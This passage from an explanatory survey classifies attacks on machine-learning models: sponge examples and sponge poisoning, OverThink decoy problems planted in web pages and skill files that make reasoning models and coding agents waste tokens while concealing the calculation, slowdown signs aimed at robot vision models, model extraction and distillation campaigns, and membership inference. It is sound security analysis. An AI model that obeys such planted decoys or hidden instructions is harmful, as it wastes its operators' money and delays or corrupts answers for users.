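Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's commercial Azure translation service, using inputs of 50 characters. Its response time rose from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. They reported the problem to Microsoft. The models in these experiments are now old, but current chatbots also write one token at a time, so longer outputs still take more computation.

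### Sponge poisoning

An attacker who uses sponge examples to slow a service down has to keep sending them. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to training, so the finished model wastes energy on everybody's ordinary inputs. As in the BadNets attack, the victim pays someone else to train a model and checks only its accuracy.

The malicious trainer chooses the model's parameters *w* to minimise

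Σ<sub>*D*</sub> *L*(*x*, *y*, *w*) − *λ* Σ<sub>*P*</sub> *E*(*x*, *w*)

The first sum is the usual measure of the model's errors on the whole training set *D*. The second covers a small part of that set, *P*, and rewards the model for activations that aren't zero. The number *λ* sets how much this reward counts. *E* adds up the following score for every activation *a* in the network:

*a*² / (*a*² + *σ*)

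If *σ* is 0.0001, an activation of 0 scores 0, an activation of 0.1 scores 0.99, and an activation of 10 scores almost exactly 1. The trainer therefore gains far more by making an inactive unit slightly active than by making an active unit stronger. Shumailov and colleagues had used a measure that grows with the size of the activations, which works badly here because the chip saves energy only when an activation is exactly zero. When Cinà and colleagues tried that measure on a network that classified pictures of faces, its energy use fell by 23% and its accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 26.9%.

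With the new measure, the attack worked on all three of their datasets. These are the results for one type of network, VGG16, when the attacker controlled 15% of the training updates:

| Images | Accuracy, clean and poisoned | Energy saved by skipping zeros, clean and poisoned | Energy use compared with the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 88.0%, 87.9% | 31.1%, 10.6% | 1.30 times |
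| Traffic signs | 93.3%, 93.2% | 29.2%, 4.4% | 1.35 times |
| Faces | 77.1%, 79.7% | 37.3%, 1.6% | 1.57 times |

A victim who tests only accuracy would accept all three models. Testing energy use as well might not help much, because the normal level varies between networks and datasets, and the attacker can lower *λ* to stay within a limit. Further training with the sign of *λ* reversed repaired the models, but a full repair took about as much training as a new model. These energy figures come from the same simulated chip, and the difference in energy use would be small on hardware that doesn't skip zeros.

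Cinà and colleagues use "availability" in both senses. They describe ordinary availability attacks as ones that compromise a model's accuracy, but they classify their own attack, which tries to preserve accuracy, as an availability violation. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), which applies the idea to devices with tight energy limits, also treats the harm as a loss of availability.

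Sponge poisoning takes effect on every input, so unlike a backdoor it has no trigger. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), also lists a version that wastes energy only when a trigger is present, and another attack that does its harm before anyone uses the model, by making training slower and more expensive.

### Decoy problems for reasoning models

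Reasoning models give attackers a new way to lengthen the output. Before answering, these models write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, which providers often hide from users but still charge for. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated problems in web pages and other material that a model reads to answer a question. The model works through the planted problem, then answers the user's question normally.

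Harder problems do not necessarily make better decoys. In early tests on three models, Sudoku puzzles used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad used only 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps they can check. Most of their decoys have the model calculate the value of a series of choices. The decoys also include a reason to do the calculation, such as an instruction to add the word "true" to the answer if the result is above 7, and an instruction not to mention the calculation.

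When OpenAI's o1 answered questions about short passages, a decoy increased its average reasoning from 160 tokens to 7,440, a factor of 46, and every answer remained correct. The increase was so large partly because the questions were easy. On general knowledge questions with longer source texts, GPT-5's average rose from 560 tokens to 3,610, while its accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell further on murder mystery puzzles, from 80% to 66%.

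Kumar and colleagues have since tested coding agents by planting decoys in the files the agents read. With a poisoned skill file, OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 used 9,175 reasoning tokens instead of 722, and its programs still passed all their tests. Codex and Claude Code used only about three or four times as many reasoning tokens as usual, but they also wrote about four times as much output because they created extra files to solve the decoy.

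Newer models have not become more resistant. On the general knowledge questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 tokens without a decoy. With a decoy, GPT-5 used 3,610 and the older o3-mini used 2,180. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 tokens and Claude 3.7 used 1,710.

Filtering the source text can turn an attack that wastes computation into one that causes wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues planted decoy problems in the source text, and wrote some so that the facts needed for the answer seemed to depend on solving them. When another model filtered the text for relevance, it removed the decoys and the extra reasoning they caused, but it also removed useful facts, which cut accuracy by about half.

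### More energy without delay

Energy and delay usually rise together, but not always. In a spiking neural network, units communicate by brief pulses, and on suitable chips a unit that sends no pulse uses almost no energy. This makes these networks attractive for small devices that are always on, but it also lets an attacker drain the battery by causing more pulses.

In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) tested an attack meant to drain a device's battery while the device keeps giving correct answers on time. They attacked three spiking neural networks, which recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. Altering each input with a separately computed change raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and the networks kept at least 98% of their original answers. Two of the three reached their final answers sooner on average.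 But computing the change for a single gesture took about four minutes, far too long for a device that processes a continuous stream of inputs.

A more practical version adds one fixed pattern to every input, which an attacker might do with a constant light in front of a camera. It raised the number of operations by only 9–24% and lowered accuracy by 5.6–10.35 percentage points. On the gesture network, the extra energy would be about 7 watt-hours over a year at one recognition per second, roughly half of what a phone battery holds. This figure is estimated from the number of operations and the published energy use per operation on Intel's Loihi chip. At that rate, the owner might notice the wrong answers before the battery drain.

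### Are these evasion attacks?

A sponge example resembles evasion in its method, because in both the attacker gives a trained model an unusual input. Cinà and colleagues therefore call sponge examples exploratory, the Berkeley scheme's term for attacks that don't interfere with training. However, the NIST taxonomy defines evasion by its result, a changed prediction, so if a spiking network still recognises the right gesture, the sponge example does not count as evasion.

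Researchers also disagree about whether a sponge example must leave the model's answer unchanged. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe the original sponge examples as preserving the model's prediction, whereas Kumar and colleagues say that earlier denial-of-service attacks on machine learning did not preserve correct outputs. Shumailov and colleagues selected their inputs only for the time or energy they consumed, and an output of thousands of characters is unlikely to be a good translation of a 50-character text. The original definition therefore does not require preserving the answer, though some later attacks aim to do so.

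An attack that makes a model reason longer can do more than delay its answer, because the extra reasoning can itself lead to worse results. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which calls its method a denial-of-service attack, cites research in which agents that reasoned too long took rogue actions or gave up early.

NIST lists energy-latency attacks under availability and links them to one capability, querying the model. That fits the test on Microsoft's translator, but an OverThink attacker can edit a web page and wait for someone else's query to lead the model to read it, which is closer to control of testing data. NIST also says these attacks need only black-box access, but most of the deployment-stage attacks in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' survey use full knowledge of the model.

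Sponge poisoning also fits NIST's scheme, as an attack that disrupts availability by poisoning a model. But NIST lists such attacks separately from energy-latency attacks, so someone who counted only the energy-latency entry would miss sponge poisoning, even though it causes the same harm.

### When only the bill grows

NIST's definition of an availability breakdown is about other people's access to a service, so an attack that only costs the service's owner money may not meet it. Kumar and colleagues point out that people who use a chatbot for free or for a flat fee don't pay for extra reasoning, but the company that runs it does.

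In practice, those people may notice a delay. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, GPT-5's extra 3,050 reasoning tokens would take about half a minute. To separate cost from delay, suppose a company has GPT-5 read 100,000 web pages every night and answer one question about each, and nobody needs the results until morning. An attacker has planted decoys in 2,000 of the pages. The token counts below are Kumar and colleagues' averages for general knowledge questions, and the price of $10 per million tokens is also theirs. The calculation excludes the cost of reading the pages and writing the visible answers, which the attack barely changes.

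| | Ordinary page | Page with a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 560 | 3,610 |
| Cost per page | $0.0056 | $0.0361 |
| Pages per night | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per night | $548.80 | $72.20 |

The attack raises the total from $560 to $621 a night, so the company loses $61 a night, or about $22,000 a year. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, the same extra tokens would cost five times as much. Nobody has to wait longer, and if the decoys work as intended, nearly all the answers are as good as before. The attack doesn't meet NIST's definition of an integrity violation or a privacy compromise either, because the attacker hasn't chosen an answer or learned anything confidential.

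But if the company has set a spending limit of $600 a night, the job stops early and about 3,400 pages go unread. The same attack is then an availability attack as well.

### When a late answer causes a wrong action

A robot's decision can be correct but come too late. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, studied robots that use a model to interpret camera images and decide what to do. The model reads any text in view, so an attacker can slow it down with a sign. One of their signs combines a calculation about an accelerating car, a choice between saving a child and avoiding a collision, and a request for a short algorithm. The most effective signs made decisions take up to 6.96 times as long when inserted into images and up to 4.74 times as long when printed.

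Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second normally takes one second to decide to brake for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. It covers 10 metres before braking and has room to stop. If the decision takes 4.74 seconds, the car would travel 47 metres before braking, so it hits the pedestrian. The model's answer, "brake", is the same in both cases.

The attacker has delayed the model's correct answer, which is a loss of availability for the model. But the delay made the car do the wrong thing, which may be exactly what the attacker wanted, so for the car as a whole the attack looks like an integrity violation. The fake stop sign that halts a fleet of taxis reverses these labels, because the classifier gives a wrong answer and the taxi service becomes unavailable.

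Han and colleagues call long outputs a "system-level availability risk", but they also say that slow decisions can affect a robot's safety and even its correctness. Shumailov and colleagues earlier warned that a sponge example might crash a car or make a guided missile lose its target. They suggest designing such systems for the slowest possible response and giving them a safe fallback. If a car stops in its lane when the model takes too long, it avoids the collision and its passengers just don't complete their trip, so the attack is on availability even at the level of the whole car.

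### Availability or a separate category?

One reason to classify these attacks as availability attacks is that conventional denial-of-service attacks also exhaust a resource, such as network capacity. Shumailov and colleagues argue that decades of experience with those attacks can help defend machine learning systems. A shared category makes that experience easier to find and lets an organisation count slowed models and overloaded websites together.

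Wasting resources can also cause a loss of service by draining a battery or using up a budget. In some of Shumailov and colleagues' tests, graphics processors became so hot that they slowed down, and sometimes their control software crashed. An unexplained rise in energy use may therefore be an early sign of an attack that later stops the service.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues instead divide attackers' objectives into accuracy, privacy and energy-latency. They note that attackers may want to raise someone's energy bill or service fees, sometimes so gradually that the increase seems negligible at first. A monitor that checks whether a service responds would not detect the increase. For language models, OWASP, a software security organisation, includes excessive costs in its entry on Unbounded Consumption.

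Separating cost from availability is also useful because protecting one can harm the other. A cloud service can add computers when responses slow down, which keeps users happy but increases the bill. It can also limit the computation for each request, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend, and return an error when a request exceeds the limit. This works well against an attacker who submits sponge examples directly, because the attacker gets the error. In an OverThink attack, however, the request comes from an innocent user, so the limit saves the owner money by denying that user an answer. If "availability" covers both harms, readers who are told that a defence protected availability can't tell which harm it prevented.

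The category proposed by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues doesn't fully solve this problem, because it combines energy use with delay. Attacks on spiking networks can increase energy use without delaying the answer, while for the car, delay matters much more than energy use.

A taxonomy is more precise if it classifies delay and lost service under availability and wasted money or energy as a separate resource harm. An attack can have both labels. The record of an attack should also identify who is harmed, because a user whose phone battery runs down and a company that pays for reasoning tokens need different protection. Known amounts are also worth including, because an extra 3,050 tokens per answer may be a minor expense for a nightly job but an unacceptable delay for a car.

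## Is copying a model through its interface theft or preparation for another attack?

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to learn its parameters or reproduce its behaviour. A company that wants a cheap copy of a rival's expensive model could send exactly the same queries as a fraudster who wants a copy of a fraud detector to study in private before trying to get past the real one.

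### Three queries and three equations

The simplest extraction takes only school algebra. Suppose a lender's website estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay a loan, and the lender approves anyone with a probability of at least 50%. The model is a logistic regression, a simple and common kind of classifier. It has two features, income *x*<sub>1</sub> and debt *x*<sub>2</sub>, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

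*z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The attacker sees *p* but not the parameters *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b*. The second formula can be inverted to give *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the parameters, and three answers are enough to find all three.

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | *z* | Equation |
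|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0759 | −2.5 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* = −2.5 |

So *b* is 0.5, *w*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *w*<sub>2</sub> is −3, and the attacker has the lender's whole model. Almost any three invented applicants would work, as long as they don't lie on one straight line when plotted by income and debt. If they did, the third equation would follow from the other two.

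Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a logistic regression with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries to copy, however much data its owner used to train it. They tested the attack on models they had trained themselves, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Each copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

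An attacker can now run the formula without paying the lender's fees. A dishonest applicant can instead use it to work out what debt to report. With an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.6, the applicant has a 38% probability, and the lender refuses the application. Setting *z* to 0 shows that a debt of 0.43 would be just low enough, so the applicant reports 0.43. The first use is theft and the second is preparation for evasion, but the lender's logs contain the same three queries in both cases.

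Tramèr and colleagues list a third motive, learning about the people in the training data. They used 41,216 queries to copy a model that recognised the faces of 40 people, then used the copy to reconstruct a recognisable picture of each person. Reconstructing the pictures directly from the original would have taken around 800,000 queries. In a rarer type of model, kernel logistic regression, some training examples are part of the model, so an attacker who recovers its parameters gets recognisable versions of those examples without a second step.

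### One layer of a commercial language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface. Nobody can copy a whole large language model by solving for all its parameters this way.

To choose each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by the parameters of its last layer. If the hidden state had only two numbers, every list of scores would be a combination of the same two lists, even with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An attacker who collected three lists would find that the third was a combination of the first two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists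 is the length of the hidden state, also called the model's width. The same calculation recovers the last layer's parameters, apart from an unknown transformation that queries alone can't fully remove.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a token that was already there, and subtracted the increase. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

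| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the test, confirmed that all five widths were correct, and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

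A single layer is not a usable model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing it and no obvious way to recover the layer before it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the lists of scores can reveal a bottleneck one layer deeper, though this is far from recovering that layer's parameters. The attack therefore steals little of use and, so far, does little to prepare for another attack. It still discloses something OpenAI wanted to keep secret, so it breaches confidentiality whatever the attacker does next.

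### A thief's copy and a scout's copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attackers who want to steal a model from those preparing a later attack on it. Attackers who want to steal the model need accuracy, meaning that the copy does the task well, while those preparing another attack often want fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones.

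Suppose the original model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly. A copy that gives the same answer as the original on every picture has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A copy that classifies all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity. The second copy would make a better product, but an attacker preparing another attack couldn't use it to find the original's mistakes.

An attacker can steal a model with few queries if they have other data. In one test, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the pictures of house numbers used to train the original model, but without their labels. The attacker used the original model to label 250 of them, then trained a copy on those and the remaining unlabeled pictures. The copy was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original, which had been trained with more than 73,000 labels.

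High fidelity is harder to achieve by training. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on pictures of clothes, using the same data, starting parameters and order of examples each time. The runs differed only through tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic, yet the resulting models agreed on just 93.7% of ordinary test pictures. They agreed on 73.6% of pictures altered to fool the original, and on 67.1% of those when the starting parameters and order also varied. An attacker preparing an evasion attack cares most about altered pictures, and the copies agreed on these much less often than on ordinary ones.

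Jagielski and colleagues avoided this problem for small networks by calculating the parameters directly. In a common type of network with one hidden layer, moving the input steadily in one direction changes the output at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off. An attacker can calculate that unit's weights from the change in rate. The method needs very precise numerical answers, and it finds only one of many equivalent networks. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves every answer the same.

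### A poor copy that helps fool the original

An attacker who copies a model to prepare another attack may not need a copy that is good overall. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained on MetaMind, an online service. They could not see the model's parameters, and it returned only its predicted digit, without a probability.

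They started with 150 images of digits, had the service label them, and trained a substitute model on the answers. They then altered each image slightly in the direction that most changed the substitute's answer, had the service label the altered images, and trained the substitute again. The number of images doubled each round. After six rounds, they used the substitute's parameters to design altered digits that people could still read, and sent these to the service's model.

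The substitute was only 81.2% accurate, but the original misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, compared with about 5% of unaltered ones. When the researchers drew the first 100 digits themselves, the substitute's accuracy fell to 67%, and the original still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. In similar attacks, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits. These models are old, and the alterations were fairly large, changing each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white.

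In a test on traffic signs, a substitute model with 60.12% accuracy produced altered signs that fooled the original about as often as those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy, or more often. An attacker who copies a model to prepare another attack needs the copy to share some of the original's weak points. Jagielski and colleagues may be right that higher fidelity helps, but these results show how much such an attacker can do without it. An investigator who finds an 81% accurate copy on a suspect's computer therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether it is a failed theft or successful preparation for another attack.

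### The copying campaigns of 2026

Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs are more dangerous than distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026, Anthropic and Google complained that other companies were distilling their models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Most were about reasoning, coding and software tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards for training another model.

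In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described over 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world.

The accusations grew during the year. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) covered Anthropic's claim against operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. By September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens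 from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies also think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

All these reports come from the companies that own the copied models or from the US government. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's February post did not include the underlying logs, so outsiders can't use it to check the attributions.

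Account evidence also shows who sent the queries better than it shows what they did with the answers. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and presents this as a reason for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But counting exchanges doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. Measuring that would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without Claude's answers.

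Anthropic's account of MiniMax fits theft better than preparation for another attack. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Switching makes sense if the goal is to copy better answers, but someone preparing to attack the older model would have had a reason to keep studying it.

### Attack or breach of terms?

Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusations in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Where that line falls depends partly on how the copier got access. ClawBeat's summary mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, and using those is unauthorised whatever the copier asks the model. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs it accuses went through resellers.

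A customer with a valid, paid account who trains a rival model on a model's answers is harder to classify. Anthropic and Google forbid such training in their terms, but both accept that distillation itself is legitimate. So do the US agencies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack requires an unauthorised result. The customer was entitled to the answers and broke the contract only afterwards, by training on them, so this is an attack only if the result is taken to be the rival model, which the customer never had permission to produce.

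Sources that call extraction an attack disagree about which property it violates. Jagielski and colleagues say confidentiality, while the NIST taxonomy classifies it as a privacy violation, using "privacy" for models as well as people. Google (2026) calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage" but says such attacks do not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services. Google makes this point to reassure ordinary users, whose own data and service are not at risk, but taken literally, the statement puts extraction outside all three traditional categories.

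Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for attacks that disclose different things. Carlini and colleagues learned parameters that OpenAI had kept secret, which is a clear breach of confidentiality. So is making Gemini print its hidden reasoning. But a provider chooses to show customers its model's ordinary answers, and a model trained on those answers can reproduce only some of the original's abilities, without revealing its parameters. One could argue that a contract forbidding this use makes those abilities restricted information. Someone who rejects that argument would record a commercial loss and a breach of contract, but no breach of confidentiality.

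Some copiers may also want a model without its safeguards. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. Google mentions an adversary who might copy a coding model to use it without restrictions. This resembles NIST's misuse category but fits it only loosely, because the harmful requests go to the copy and may never reach the developer's own model.

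### A separate attack or just a step?

Vassilev and colleagues classify extraction as a privacy attack in the NIST taxonomy, but also say that it is often a step towards other attacks. A record can capture both points if it has separate columns for the immediate damage and the final aim. In the lending example, the immediate damage is that the lender's model parameters are disclosed, and the final aim may be free predictions or an undeserved loan.

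Some extractions may not deserve their own record. The owner of the digit classifier has lost very little when someone trains an 81% accurate substitute, since almost anyone could train a better digit classifier from public data. In that case, copying is a step in an evasion attack. The lender, however, has lost a secret model even if nobody ever misuses it, so the copying is an attack by itself. This distinction depends on the owner's loss, which an investigator can often establish without knowing the attacker's intent.

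The attacker's knowledge is harder to record because it changes during the attack. The applicant begins with black-box knowledge of the lending model and knows every parameter after three queries.

| Attack | Knowledge of the original at the start | Knowledge at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lending model | its two features and type | every parameter |
| Last layer of a language model | its ordinary outputs | its width and almost all of its last layer |
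| Digit substitute | its task | labels for several thousand images, and every parameter of the substitute |
| Distillation | its ordinary outputs | many more outputs, and every parameter of the new model |

Even the applicant in the lending row doesn't quite gain white-box knowledge, because NIST's definition includes full knowledge of the training data. The applicant instead has gray-box knowledge, a label that also covers someone who knows only a model's architecture. But knowing the training data would not help the applicant choose which debt to report, because that choice depends only on the parameters.

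Papernot and colleagues call their attack black-box, while Jagielski and colleagues describe extraction as turning a black-box attacker into a white-box one. Both descriptions are right, because the attacker has black-box access to the original model and white-box access to the copy. A useful record would therefore list what the attacker knew about the original before and after the extraction and, separately, whether the attacker had a copy. An organisation that records only "black-box access" might decide not to test for white-box attacks, even though an attacker could use a copy to design them.

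### Does the purpose change the defence?

When a model is large, query limits hinder theft more than preparation for another attack, because stealing the model takes enough answers to reproduce its abilities. Limits are useless for the lending model, where three queries are enough for either purpose. Attackers can also evade them easily by using many accounts. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 per account, which a busy customer could easily match. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt.

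Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many scores anyone could learn for a given prompt, but a provider could enforce the limit only by pooling all its users' queries, which would put those users' privacy at risk.

Less detailed outputs can slow extraction, but the benefit depends on which details the attacker needs. Rounding the lender's answers to whole percentages would give the attacker 0.49, 1.95 and −2.93 instead of 0.5, 2 and −3. The applicant would still conclude that a debt of 0.43 is low enough. When probabilities were withheld, some of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested took up to 100 times as many queries to copy, though the copies still agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs. Papernot and colleagues used only labels, so withholding probabilities would not have affected their attack.

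Hiding a language model's reasoning seems to work better against thieves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These figures measure how much distillers collect, and a smaller amount might still be useful to them.

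Thieves can also switch to another model. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, citing people with direct knowledge, reports that Chinese developers have turned to Gemini since Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. Thieves can switch because any strong model will do. An attacker who copies Claude to prepare an attack on it gains much less from studying Gemini, so the same restriction may hinder that attacker for longer, provided that the attacker needs the hidden information.

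Google also uses defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. These are aimed at theft, but they might also hinder someone who copies the model to prepare another attack. Papernot and colleagues' results suggest that even a fairly inaccurate copy can reveal the original's weak points, so the copy's worse performance on its task would not be enough to show that the defence had prevented such preparation.

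Proof of copying helps only if the owner can examine the copy. Adi and colleagues proposed a watermark in which the owner trains a model to give unlikely answers to secret inputs. Such a watermark could support a claim against a company that sells its copy. But it may not carry over to a thief's copy, because the thief's queries might never include the secret inputs and the thief has no reason to reproduce odd answers. A scout's copy is more faithful and so more likely to carry the watermark, but a scout is also more likely to keep the copy private, where the owner can't check it.

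The best protection against someone who copies a model to prepare another attack may be to make that attack fail even if they know the model perfectly. For example, the lender can check reported debts against bank records before approving a loan. The applicant would then gain nothing by reporting 0.43, but a rival could still copy the model with three queries.

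## Does membership inference breach privacy or confidentiality?

In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a record learns only whether a model's training data included it. By contrast, an attacker who copies a lender's model learns its parameters, but not necessarily whose loans the lender used to train it. Membership inference can breach privacy, confidentiality, both or neither, depending on whom the result concerns and who was keeping it secret.

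### The attack as a game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it, and flips a coin. The challenger then picks a record from the training set on heads, or a fresh one from the population on tails. The attacker sees the record and its correct label, queries the model, and answers "member" or "non-member".

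Two rates describe the attacker's performance: the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members it labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members it labels as members. Yeom and colleagues call TPR minus FPR the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker that is always right.

A simple membership inference attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the record was part of that data. The attacker picks a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data, and classifies any record with a lower loss as a member.

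An even cruder version checks only whether the model labels the record correctly. Suppose a classifier is right about all its training records and 85% of new ones. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the classifier is right has a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 85% and an advantage of 0.15. Yeom and colleagues prove that this advantage always equals the gap between the two accuracies. A model that overfits, doing much better on its training data than on new data, therefore reveals membership.

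A model can also reveal membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training program that uses a secret key to turn each record into a scrambled input and label, then adds these pairs to the training data. An attacker with the key can scramble a record the same way and check whether the model returns the matching label. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs. Like a backdoor, this version of the attack starts in training, although most taxonomies place membership inference in deployment.

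### Why average accuracy misleads

The attacker in the 85% classifier example has an advantage but labels nearly everyone a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with the loss threshold in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They tested it on an image classifier with 92% accuracy, using equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified no members. It was much better at identifying non-members, since the 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members.

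Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy can mislead. The first determines with certainty whether a known 0.1% of people were in the training data and guesses about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is practically useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

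They also designed a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, which accounts for the fact that some records are easier than others. The attacker trains many models on random samples of similar data, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the record's losses in the first group and another to its losses in the second, and compares how likely each curve makes the loss that the target model gives:

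*Λ* = *p*(loss | trained with the record) / *p*(loss | trained without it)

In this invented example, two pictures have the same loss in the target model, and every bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Picture | Average loss if trained with it | Average loss if trained without it | Loss in the target model | *Λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Unusual | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90 |

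A loss threshold would classify both pictures the same way. LiRA's score slightly favours "non-member" for the ordinary picture, which models classify easily even without training on it, and strongly favours "member" for the unusual one. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

Even a low FPR can produce many false accusations if members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, therefore judge attacks by precision, the share of accused records that really are members. If a fraction *p* of the candidates are members,

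precision = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR)

They assume that 10% of candidates are members and require a precision of at least 95%. At an FPR of 0.1%, an attack then needs a TPR of about 17%. The attack on small images in *Truth Serum* had a TPR of 7% at that FPR, which gives a precision of 89%. Poisoning the training data raised the TPR to 59%, which would give a precision of 98%, so poisoning can make an attack meet their requirement.

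### Results on language models

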